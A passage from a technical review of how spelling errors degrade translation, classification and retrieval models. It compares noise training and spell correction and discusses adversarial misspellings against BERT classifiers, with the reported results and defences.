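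The researchers put one error into each of 10% to 100% of the words in a standard test set. Each error was a pair of swapped letters, a missing letter, a doubled letter or a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a reference, and always gave it the correctly spelled source. They fitted a straight line to the losses at each error rate, and its slope estimates how many COMET points a model would lose if every word contained an error. These results are for translation from German into English.

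| Model | Parameters | Score on correct text | Swap | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 74 million | 88.24 | −65.80 | −54.17 | −35.17 | −64.46 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 89.31 | −18.20 | −16.51 | −4.02 | −20.17 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 89.62 | −28.54 | −19.34 | −4.13 | −29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 89.64 | −4.36 | −6.55 | −1.36 | −9.17 |

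The best and worst models are only 1.4 points apart on correct text, but the gap would be over 60 points with a swap in every word. The differences are much smaller at realistic error rates. If the linear trend holds at the rate Michel and Neubig found in English Reddit comments, keyboard typos would lower OPUS's score from English into French by about 1.6 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.2.

Size and training on many languages don't fully explain the improvement. Peters and Martins found that M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality from swaps as OPUS did, while an NLLB model of about the same size did almost as well as the largest one. They did not identify the cause. One possibility is that some models' ordinary training text contained more misspellings, but the experiment didn't test this.

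Tokenization also explains little of the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5. A keyboard typo in every English word raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Both models therefore received badly broken words, but the estimated loss when translating into French was 73 points for OPUS and 8 for GPT-3.5. Most of the difference probably comes from how well each model interprets the pieces.

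Peters and Martins also translated tweets from a collection that pairs each one with a manually cleaned version. The annotators had changed between 7% and 9% of the words, presumably including abbreviations as well as misspellings. There were no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used an automatic quality estimator to compare the translations of the original and cleaned tweets. From German into English, translations of the original tweets scored lower by 4.04 points for OPUS, 2.70 for NLLB, 2.18 for Tower and 1.32 for GPT-3.5.

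The most and least robust models were the same on the artificial typos as on the tweets. But NLLB ranked ahead of Tower on the artificial typos and behind it on the tweets, and the gaps between models were larger on the artificial typos. OPUS lost seven times as many points as GPT-3.5 to keyboard typos but only three times as many on the tweets. These ratios are only roughly comparable because the two tests use different scores.

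The larger models also did better on Michel and Neubig's Reddit comments. From French into English, GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 4.7 COMET points, compared with 0.2 on the standard test set. Better handling of typos is probably not the main reason. Running a spelling corrector on the English comments before translation lowered every model's score by at least a point, which suggests that there were few errors to fix.

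### Which of the 2018 failures persist

Simple typos make translation quality collapse in the transformers OPUS and M2M, as they did in the older recurrent networks. NLLB and Tower avoid the collapse, but their quality still falls a lot when most words contain an error. The problem was largely gone in GPT-3.5 for input in English, German, French and Portuguese.

The model did much worse with Korean input. Swapped keystrokes in every word would lower its score by about 21 points from Korean into English, compared with 4 to 7 points for the other languages. Its tokenizer splits Korean into such small pieces that a typo leaves more of the token sequence unchanged than with OPUS or NLLB, so broken tokens are again unlikely to explain the drop.

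NLLB and GPT-3.5 still produced fluent mistranslations, like the charCNN on the Cambridge passage. Their translations worsened as the number of swaps in the French source rose, but the English remained fluent.

These results cover models released by early 2024. Zhao and colleagues have since tested newer language models on translation with MulTypo's keyboard slips. Peters and Martins didn't repeat Belinkov and Bisk's test with injected natural misspellings, and their four typo types don't include sound-based spellings or wrong verb forms, so their results can't show whether the 56% to 69% losses on natural misspellings have shrunk as much as the losses on swapped letters.

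## Training on misspelled text, and correcting it first

Developers can try to prevent these losses by adding misspellings to the training text, so that the model learns to handle them, or by running a spelling corrector on the input first. Researchers disagree about whether training on random errors prepares a model for the mistakes people make.

### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk retrained their charCNN on altered copies of the TED talks. They made one fixed copy for each kind of error and altered as many words as in the matching test, so the keyboard copy has a typo in every word. For copies with mixed errors, they chose one kind of error at random for each sentence. The table gives BLEU scores for German.

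| Errors in training | Correct text | Adjacent swaps | Full scrambles | Keyboard typos | Injected natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| adjacent swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| full scrambles | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| scrambles and typos | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
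| injected natural misspellings | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| scrambles, typos and natural misspellings | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Noise training almost eliminated the damage when the test errors were the same kind as the training errors, as Heigold and colleagues had found, but it rarely helped with other kinds. The exception was training on full scrambles, which also helped with swaps, presumably because a swap is a mild scramble, though training on swaps did almost nothing for scrambles.

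Training on scrambled words and typos together raised the German score on natural misspellings by only 1.57 points, or 8% of the points lost to the misspellings. The French score rose from 17.42 to 18.71, and the Czech score fell from 10.20 to 8.72. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that only models trained on natural errors can translate them reasonably well.

### Misspellings learned as vocabulary

The training and test errors came from the same list, which makes the score of 34.59 less impressive. The German list has about 3,400 misspellings of 1,344 words, and the program used them to replace 37% of the 4 million words in the training text. Each misspelling therefore occurred more than 400 times on average, so the model could learn "Trozdem" as another German word.

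Belinkov and Bisk noticed the overlap and checked how many test words were missing from the training text. They found about the same share missing with natural misspellings as with correct text. The test was therefore no easier than an ordinary one, but the misspelled words were also about as likely to have appeared in this model's training text as correct words are for a model trained on correct text.

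The model's score on correct text, 25.79, was almost nine points lower than its score on misspelled text, which also suggests memorisation. The program had replaced every word for which it had an error, so the correct spellings of those words hardly ever appeared in training. A model that had learned how misspellings relate to correct words should still have scored well on correct text. The typo-trained model scored 32.87 on it, although every word in its training text had a typo. It had probably seen common words in many variants, each a letter away from the correct spelling.

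Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, split their list of natural misspellings, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other. The model performed much like one trained without added errors. They don't give the scores, and splitting the list also left fewer errors to learn from. But this result and the poor score on correct text suggest that most of the gain from 14.02 to 34.59 came from memorizing particular misspellings.

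### A mixture of random errors

The main experiment by Karpukhin and colleagues tested whether random errors could work after all. They used TED talks in the same three languages and took natural misspellings from the same kinds of sources. During training, a program left each word unchanged with probability 60%, or made one of four errors with probability 10% each: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one, or swapping two neighbouring letters. It generated new errors on each pass through the training text. The model was a transformer that used a charCNN to build its word vectors.

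The table gives BLEU scores at several error rates, where the error rate is the share of test words replaced with a natural misspelling. The last column shows how much of the clean-trained model's BLEU loss was recovered by training on misspelled text, as a share of that loss.

| Source language | Error rate in words | Clean-trained | Noise-trained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | – |
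| | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | – |
| | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | – |
| | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | none |
| | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

Only the first version of the paper, from February 2019, includes the rows with the lowest nonzero error rates. The other scores are the same in the published version, from November 2019.

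Noise training recovered half of the German loss at the highest error rate and lowered the score on correct text by only 0.67 BLEU points. The highest error rates differ between the languages, so the results are easier to compare using the previous section's rough estimate, which converts BLEU losses into mistranslated words. By this estimate, noise training reduced the number of mistranslated words per 100 misspelled words from 84 to 34 in German, from 73 to 47 in French and from 74 to 55 in Czech.

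The model trained on clean text lost about 0.5 to 0.7 BLEU points for each additional 1% of misspelled words at the lower error rates, and slightly less at the highest. At rates of about 2% to 3%, similar to that of the English Reddit comments, there is therefore little loss to recover. Noise training raised the score by 0.22 points in German and 1.15 in French, and lowered it by 0.12 in Czech.

### Why the results differ

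Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their success to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used. To test this, they trained German models with each of the four error types alone and with each type left out in turn. On natural misspellings at the highest error rate, a model trained without errors scored 12.49 and one trained on all four types scored 23.34.

| Type of error | Training with only this type | Training with the other three |
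|---|---|---|
| deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion helps most and insertion second, and Karpukhin and colleagues report the same trend in French and Czech. Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard typos and swaps belong to the two types that help least on their own. In the first version of their paper, Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions work because they change the distances between letters, so the encoder has to tolerate letters in unexpected places. This conjecture fits how a missing letter affects a charCNN's filters.

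The models were also trained on different numbers of errors, since removing a type from the mixture presumably left more words unaltered. But that can't explain the effect of deletion, because training on deletions alone, in 10% of words, worked better than training on the other three types combined. Replacement is harder to interpret, because training on it alone slightly lowered the score, but leaving it out of the mixture also lowered the score, by 3 points.

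Karpukhin and colleagues also found that about 66% of the natural errors in German, 36% in French and 55% in Czech consist of a single edit of one of their four types. Noise training recovered more where this share was higher, except in Czech, where it recovered the least. Most of the single-edit errors in Czech are replacements, and Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random replacements may imitate real ones poorly.

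The Czech result and the importance of deletion may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model is again recovering some words from memory. Suppose a five-letter word occurs 1,000 times in the training text. In each pass, the program deletes a letter from it about 100 times, so each of the five possible results appears about 20 times. It also replaces a letter about 100 times, but there are 125 possible results (with a 26-letter alphabet). The model therefore probably sees most single-letter deletions of common words, including the ones in the test. Memory explains insertions less well, because they have even more possible results. Separate scores for test misspellings that had and had not appeared in training would show whether memory is the reason, but the paper doesn't give any.

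The errors Belinkov and Bisk trained on were also heavier, and they stayed the same in every pass. That may be why training on scrambles and typos lowered their score on correct text by 2.76 points, four times the drop from Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture. These differences probably aren't the main reason for the poor transfer to natural misspellings, because Karpukhin and colleagues used light errors that were new in every pass, and training with replacements alone still didn't help, while swaps alone added only 1.55 points.

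The architecture could matter too. Belinkov and Bisk used a recurrent network with filters six letters wide, while Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer and, following Kim and colleagues, filters of several widths. Without noise training, the newer design was no more robust, and in German it lost slightly more from natural misspellings, but it may still have been better at learning from errors. The encoder made a large difference in Belinkov and Bisk's own results. After training on all three kinds of error in French, their charCNN scored 31.77 on natural misspellings, while meanChar, which averages a word's letters, scored 2.76.

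Training Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN on the newer mixture would distinguish between these explanations. For now, the best-supported explanation is the lack of deletions and insertions.

### No gain on Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on Michel and Neubig's Reddit comments, with no added errors. Noise training lowered the score from 21.1 to 20.6 from English into French and raised it from 23.6 to 24.1 from French into English. They call this a preliminary finding because they didn't try many mixtures of errors.

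They expected little improvement because the comments contain few misspellings. Many of the unusual spellings are also too far from the standard form for a single random edit to imitate. For example, "catho", short for "catholique", is missing five letters, which the writer left out on purpose.

*Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports a much larger gain on these comments, from 14.42 to 20.49 BLEU. In its most successful method, a translation model generated the noisy training text, and the translations became much more informal. Another method in the paper changes letters and also inserts emoticons, profanities and very common words. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't measure how much the misspellings contributed. The gain may therefore come mostly from imitating the style of the comments.

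### Noise training in newer models

Tao and colleagues tested noise training on sentence-embedding models, which learn from pairs of sentences with similar meanings. They trained two BERT models in the same way, except that in half of one model's pairs, the second sentence was a copy of the first with some characters randomly replaced. When 10% of the characters in the test were replaced, the noise-trained model kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other. Most of the decline remained, and noise training slightly lowered the score on correct text.

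This training helped only with character errors. Training on a mixture of character errors, keyboard typos and word-level errors protected the model against character errors at least as well, and the model remained robust to missing words.

Tao and colleagues continued training the upper layers of language models on damaged text, then measured how much 10% character noise changed the models' next-token predictions. The average divergence fell from 0.30 to 0.17, and by the same amount when the training text had damaged words instead of damaged characters. This looks like the transfer between error types that Belinkov and Bisk rarely found. However, the results don't include models that received the same extra training on undamaged text, so the damage may not be the cause. The divergence would also fall if a model became less sensitive to its input.

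Classification accuracy is a better measure of whether the training helps. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to sort news articles into four topics and to judge whether reviews were favourable. The table shows the models' accuracy with different percentages of characters replaced.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning text | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | clean | 67% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
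| | with errors | 68% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | clean | 90% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| | with errors | 87% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news | clean | 76% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| | with errors | 72% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | clean | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| | with errors | 91% | 88% | 77% | 74% |

The paper's main text reports only the small model's results on news and the large model's on reviews, and concludes that noise training preserves accuracy on clean text. For the small model on reviews and the large model on news, noise training lowered accuracy at every error rate up to 20%, including on clean text. It helped in all four cases only when the program replaced 30% of characters. That rate damages about 83% of five-letter words, which is more than most people misspell.

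Adding noise training to a finished model can also work poorly. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of trained models on character errors. With larger training steps, accuracy on the original tasks fell to almost zero. Smaller steps preserved the original accuracy but improved accuracy on damaged reviews by only 5 to 8 points.

### Correcting the text with a spell checker

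A correction program leaves the model unchanged, so it also works with systems that users can't retrain. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate. They ran texts with injected natural misspellings through Google's spell checker, accepted the first suggestion for every error it found, and translated the result.

| Source language | Correct text | Misspelled | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
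| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell checker recovered 18% of the lost BLEU points in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations worse. It often had only one suggestion in French and German, but in Czech it often offered a long list of inflected forms, and choosing the right one probably requires knowing the sentence's grammar.

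This test was crude because a person would not always accept the first suggestion. The misspellings were also harder to correct than usual, since they affected about half the words and left little correct context. A better corrector would use whatever context there was, which is also the only way to detect real-word errors.

### Correction compared with noise training

Náplava and colleagues directly compared training on misspelled text with correcting it first. For the first approach, they used their generator, KaziText, to add errors to training text, and trained models on a mixture of the original and altered versions. For the second, they used a grammar-correction system to correct text before giving it to a model trained on clean text. The correction system was a neural network that had achieved the best published results for Czech, German and Russian.

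Correcting the text first worked better for grammatical analysis of words and sentences and for finding names, while training on misspelled text worked better for translation. Náplava and colleagues had expected this because a translation model learns from a very large collection of sentence pairs, enough to learn about errors as well. The other tasks have little annotated text, so learning the task and the errors at the same time is harder. The results fit this explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, finding a word's dictionary form requires getting every letter right, which favours a system that corrects the spelling first.

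Both approaches did worse than the clean-trained model on clean text, though only very slightly in translation. They began to outperform it at fairly low error rates, of up to 5% of tokens. For grammatical analysis of Czech, noise training worked best when the training text had about as many errors as the test text, so a developer needs some idea of how many errors users will make.

The scores of models trained on clean text fell roughly linearly as the share of altered tokens rose to 30%. The decline was similar across groups of writers, so Náplava and colleagues conclude that the number of errors matters far more than the mix of types. There were exceptions on particular tasks, as wrong capitals made models much worse at finding names, and removing all the accents from Czech text lowered translation quality by about 10 BLEU points.

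Their test on the naturally misspelled Czech sentences from reverso.net is the most informative. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

| System | Sentences as typed | Sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| clean-trained | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| noise-trained | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| correction program and clean-trained model | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Correcting the sentences by hand improved the clean-trained model's score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered 3.7 of these points, or about half, while the correction program recovered only 0.8.

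A shared list of errors can't explain this gain, as it could for Belinkov and Bisk's natural-error training, so the gain is good evidence that training on synthetic errors can help with natural ones. But KaziText estimates its errors from the mistakes of Czech writers, and also imitates errors in grammar, punctuation and word choice. The test doesn't show whether random letter changes would have worked as well, or how much of the gain came from misspelled words.

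### Correction before stronger models

Correction helps a model less if the model already handles typos well. Peters and Martins tested this on English-to-French translation with two correctors. JamSpell is a fast spell checker that uses only short sequences of words as context. The other was mT5, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct errors using the whole sentence.

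Missing letters, which are common in natural misspellings, were the hardest errors to repair. Peters and Martins compared the corrected text with the original using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short letter sequences two texts share. When every word had lost a letter, JamSpell raised the score from 47.0 to 63.5 and mT5 raised it to 83.2. When the errors were swapped letters, JamSpell raised it from 40.0 to 75.5 and mT5 raised it to 85.8.

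When at least half of the words contained an error, correction with mT5 improved the small OPUS model's translations by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower improved less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. On clean, edited text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered them by more than half a point.

With Tower as the translation model, both spelling correctors worsened more translations of the Reddit comments than they improved. mT5 improved 29.2% and worsened 34.5%, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text and probably treated some slang and names as errors.

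Peters and Martins also calculated the scores each system would get if it always chose the best of three translations, one of the original comment and one of each of two corrected versions. OPUS's score would rise from 77.51 to 78.65 and GPT-3.5's from 81.33 to 82.16. These figures are optimistic because the choice depends on the reference translation, and the best of three attempts will usually beat a single one even if the differences are random. Training OPUS on translated Reddit comments helped it more than choosing the best translation would, raising its score to 79.37 without any correction.

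## Classifiers under accidental and chosen misspellings

A translation system has to deal with every word of a text, but a classifier only has to choose a label. In the review "I watched the film with my sister on Friday and thought it was superb", a typo in "sister" could spoil part of a translation but shouldn't change the label. A typo that makes "superb" unreadable to the model could change it, because the other thirteen words don't show whether the reviewer liked the film.

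A typo in a random word of this review has a one in fourteen chance of hitting "superb". Michel and Neubig found about two misspellings per 100 words in English Reddit comments. At that rate, writers would misspell "superb" by accident in roughly one such review in fifty, while someone who wants the classifier to fail would misspell it every time.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Tests with random errors estimate how often a classifier is right on average. Tests with *chosen errors*, usually called adversarial errors, search for a misspelling that makes it fail. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, define a classifier's robustness to chosen errors as

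*R* = E*ₛ* [ min over *s′* in *A*(*s*) of **1**(*C*(*s′*) = *y*) ]

Here *A*(*s*) is the set of all permitted misspelled versions of the text *s*, *C*(*s′*) is the label the classifier gives to one of them, and *y* is the correct label. **1**(…) equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and E*ₛ* is the average over all texts. Because of the minimum, a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels every version correctly. If the classifier mislabels one version in 1,000, its accuracy on that text is 99.9% under random errors, but the text counts as a failure in *R*.

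Worst-case accuracy shows whether a harmful misspelling exists, but not how likely anyone is to type it. But people misspell words on purpose to get past spam and abuse filters, so the worst case matters in practice for some classifiers.

### One chosen letter

Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank were favourable. Their program misspelled the reviews by swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with a letter from a neighbouring key. It never changed a word's first or last letter, and it skipped very common words and words of fewer than four letters. It tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. If none did, in the two-edit test the program kept the edit that left the classifier least confident and tried a second edit in the remaining words. This shortcut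 can miss harmful pairs of edits, so the true worst-case accuracy for two edits may be lower than the table shows.

| Input | Correct text | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT was the best classifier on correct text, but after one chosen edit it did worse than both models that look up whole words. In one example, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" switched the classification of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" from favourable to unfavourable. People could still recognise the original opinion in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier.

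Pruthi and colleagues describe the result as a fall to the level of random guessing, but accuracy can fall below 50% here. A classifier that made a new random guess for each spelling would almost certainly be wrong on at least one of several hundred.

The number of spellings also explains why splitting words into smaller units can help an attacker. There are 126 ways to add one letter inside "superb". A word model turns nearly all of these strings into the same unknown symbol, so they give the attacker only one input to try. A character or word-piece model receives a different input for each string, and only one of them has to cause a mistake. The results for single types of edit fit this explanation. BERT's accuracy was 64.1% after a swap, which allows few spellings, and 46.2% after an added letter, which allows many. The word model's accuracy differed much less, at 64.3% and 60.0%.

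This advantage of word models applies to chosen misspellings. A typist who misspells "superb" by accident doesn't try 126 versions, so the remaining letters or pieces may help the model more than an unknown symbol would.

### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Training on misspelled text did little to protect BERT against edits chosen to fool it. After further training on reviews with random one-letter edits, its accuracy under one chosen edit was 41.0%, lower than before that training. Training on edits that had fooled the classifier raised accuracy only to 47.0%. The researchers report that the models didn't cope with edits to words they hadn't seen in training.

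Their own defence corrects the text first. For this they trained the semi-character network described earlier to restore misspelled words in film reviews. The network knows 10,000 words, and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling the rest:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the writer typed it.
- The neutral option replaces it with "a", a word that is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews.
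- The background option asks a second network, which learned about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.

To explain why these options differ, they measured *sensitivity*, the variety of inputs that an attacker can still produce after correction. They took one random word in each sentence, generated its *n* permitted misspellings, ran them through the recogniser, and counted the *u* different inputs that reached the classifier. Sensitivity is the average of *u*/*n*. If all 126 versions of "superb" with an added letter come out as "superb", or all as "a", the ratio is 1/126, or 0.8%. If all pass through unchanged, it is 100%.

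| Placed in front of BERT | Words wrong after correction | Sensitivity | Accuracy, correct text | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline, a spell checker | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| recogniser, background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
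| recogniser, neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The background option restored the most words, but the neutral option protected BERT slightly better. With one chosen edit, accuracy also varied with sensitivity for the word model and the character model, but the model that read both words and characters did equally well with the pass-through and neutral options. These results give the idea reasonable support, though they come from only a few systems and some of the differences are small.

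The test also favours this recogniser. Swapping inner letters doesn't change a semi-character network's input, so BERT with the neutral option scored 88.3% with zero, one or two swaps. The program also never changed a word's first or last letter, which the network relies on most.

The neutral option, which throws away unknown words, replaced some correctly spelled names. This lowered BERT's accuracy on correct text from 89% to 84% when the task was to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. *CharBERT* (2020), which adds character information to BERT, reports that the pass-through recogniser also changed correct words and clearly lowered scores on unaltered text.

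### BERT on misspelled film reviews

Other papers report tests of BERT on the same collection of reviews with less thorough searches or random errors. They include *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021). The scores are accuracy, except in *Noisy Text Data*, which uses F1. F1 combines the share of favourable reviews a model finds with the share of its favourable labels that are correct.

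| Study | Source of the errors | Amount | Correct text | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | synthetic, chosen from all permitted edits | one per review | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues | mostly synthetic, chosen, in the most informative word | one per review | 92.9 | 69.0 |
| Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues | mostly synthetic, chosen, in a random word | one per review | 92.9 | 86.1 |
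| Kumar and colleagues | synthetic, random neighbouring keys | 5% of characters | 89 | 80 |
| Moradi and Samwald | synthetic, random neighbouring key | one per review | 92.2 | 75.5 |
| Moradi and Samwald | injected natural, from a Wikipedia list | one per review | 92.2 | 62.0 |

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues used the model's gradient to find the informative words, those whose vectors, if changed slightly, would most increase the model's error. Their program then tried several typos in the word and kept the most harmful one. Most of the typos it tried were keyboard slips, but some came from sound-based rules and Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. They appear to have kept the most harmful typo even in the "random" condition, where only the word was chosen at random. That would explain why accuracy in that condition fell to 39.3% with ten typos, well below what guessing would achieve.

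Ten typos in the least informative words lowered accuracy only to 83.9%, even though the program chose those typos too. This is the clearest evidence that a classifier can still label text correctly despite many typos, as long as they aren't in the informative words.

Typos chosen to mislead BERT did much less harm to other classifiers. In this comparison, one typo in the most informative word lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 70.3%, while the accuracy of an older network with whole-word vectors fell only from 85.4% to 79.0%. Adding character information to the older network raised its figures to 85.7% and 79.8%. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that character information makes the model more robust, but the gain on misspelled text is only half a point larger than the gain on correct text.

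They also tested BERT on questions whose answers it had to copy from a passage. One chosen typo in a random word of the question reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%. They take this to mean that question answering is more brittle than sentiment classification. Question answering is also easier to attack, because an attack succeeds if the answer is off by one word, whereas an attack on a sentiment classifier has to reverse the predicted sentiment.

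Kumar and colleagues were building a chat system to screen job applicants, many of whom made frequent typing mistakes on their phones. They replaced random characters in both the training and test text with characters from neighbouring keys. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.70 on the Stanford reviews and from 0.93 to 0.62 on longer IMDB film reviews. On a test of sentence similarity, the correlation between its scores and people's ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.65.

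These drops are surprising because the model had trained on the same kind of error, which usually helps. At 20%, F1 on the IMDB reviews was only 0.44, although a long review contains many clues to the writer's opinion. The fine-tuning may have gone badly, in which case the scores are a poor measure of how much information the typos destroyed.

Kumar and colleagues blame the tokenizer, which splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". They tried two other ways of splitting the text, and both did worse. But BERT had never trained with either, and its score on correctly spelled text also fell, from 0.89 to 0.69 with one and 0.73 with the other. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the harm from misspellings comes from tokenization.

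Moradi and Samwald's results are the hardest to reconcile with the others. A single random typo cost their BERT model about 14 to 17 points, depending on the type, while Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues lost only 7 points to a typo chosen for its harm in a random word. Random typos should be milder. Moradi and Samwald used a larger version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference. (They also describe the task as having five sentiment labels, although scores above 90% suggest two.)

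The paper's test with injected natural misspellings produced the largest drop for all four models on all five tasks. BERT lost 32 points on sorting questions by type, 30 on the reviews, 23 on picking out sentences that answer a question, 21 on finding names, and 14 on sentence similarity. However, the program can only alter texts that contain a word on Wikipedia's list, and the paper compares the altered texts with the whole test set. The altered texts may have been harder to begin with. A fair comparison would score the same texts before and after the change.

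One of the four models, ELMo, builds its word vectors from letters. Character errors, including wrong capitals, lowered its score on the reviews by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 17.4 for BERT. But ELMo scored 4.6 points lower than BERT without the errors, so it was only slightly ahead on misspelled text, with 64.1% against 62.0% on the natural misspellings.

### CharacterBERT

ELMo and BERT differ in many ways besides their input. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison by replacing BERT's word-piece vocabulary with ELMo's charCNN, whose filters are one to seven letters wide. They trained a standard BERT and a CharacterBERT on the same general and medical texts.

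The misspelling test used pairs of clinical sentences, and the model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The errors were synthetic, with one letter removed, added, replaced or swapped in each affected word. On correct text, CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead of the subword model. When each test word had a 40% chance of an error, it was about five points ahead. Adding errors to the training text made both models more robust, but CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

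The five-point gain is modest, and it came at an error rate far above that of most user text. CharacterBERT also took 55 hours to train, against 26.5 for BERT, mainly because it is trained to predict whole words from a list of 100,000. The two models therefore had different prediction targets as well as different inputs, so the charCNN may not account for the whole gain.

### Misspelled search queries

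Search queries resemble the review that depends on "superb" because they have few words and most of them matter. Changing one token therefore affects a short keyword query more than a longer one, as *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) points out. Misspellings are also common in searches. *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) puts the share of online shopping queries with errors at roughly 13%. If those queries average three words, between 4% and 5% of the words are misspelled.

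A *dense retriever* turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages that score highest against the query. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) gives the usual training loss as

*L* = −log [ e^*s*(*q*, *p*⁺) / (e^*s*(*q*, *p*⁺) + Σ e^*s*(*q*, *p*⁻)) ]

where *s*(*q*, *p*) is the score of passage *p* for query *q*, *p*⁺ is a relevant passage and the sum covers the irrelevant passages *p*⁻. The loss is small when the relevant passage scores far above the others. If the training queries are all correctly spelled, nothing in this loss pushes a misspelled query towards the right passage.

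*A Multimodal Dense Retrieval Approach for Speech-Based Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) summarises two studies by Zhuang and Zuccon. In 2021 they found that dense retrievers did poorly on questions with typos, and proposed adding typos to the training questions. In 2022 they made the retriever more robust by replacing BERT with CharacterBERT, and improved it further with a method called self-teaching. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) describes self-teaching as training on correct and misspelled queries with a second term in the loss. This term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so minimising it trains the model to rank passages the same way for a misspelled query as for the correct one. The 2022 paper on speech recognition errors calls CharacterBERT with self-teaching the best dense retriever for typos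 at that time.

Walmart's system also trains on synthetic errors, although the site already has a spell checker. The generator changes a query half the time. One operation puts a space inside a word, because shoppers type "air tag" when they want an "airtag". The generator does not change numbers, because a different digit in "iPhone 14" would mean a different product.

Misspelled questions can still lower the accuracy of systems that combine a retriever with a large language model. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could look up passages with a dense retriever before answering. With one method of deciding when to search, spelling errors lowered its accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on questions that combine several facts, and from 27.6% to 17.6% on simpler ones. Grammar errors lowered it only to 35.6% and 24.4%.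 The misspelled question reaches both the retriever and the language model, so these scores don't show which of them fails.

### Newer classifiers

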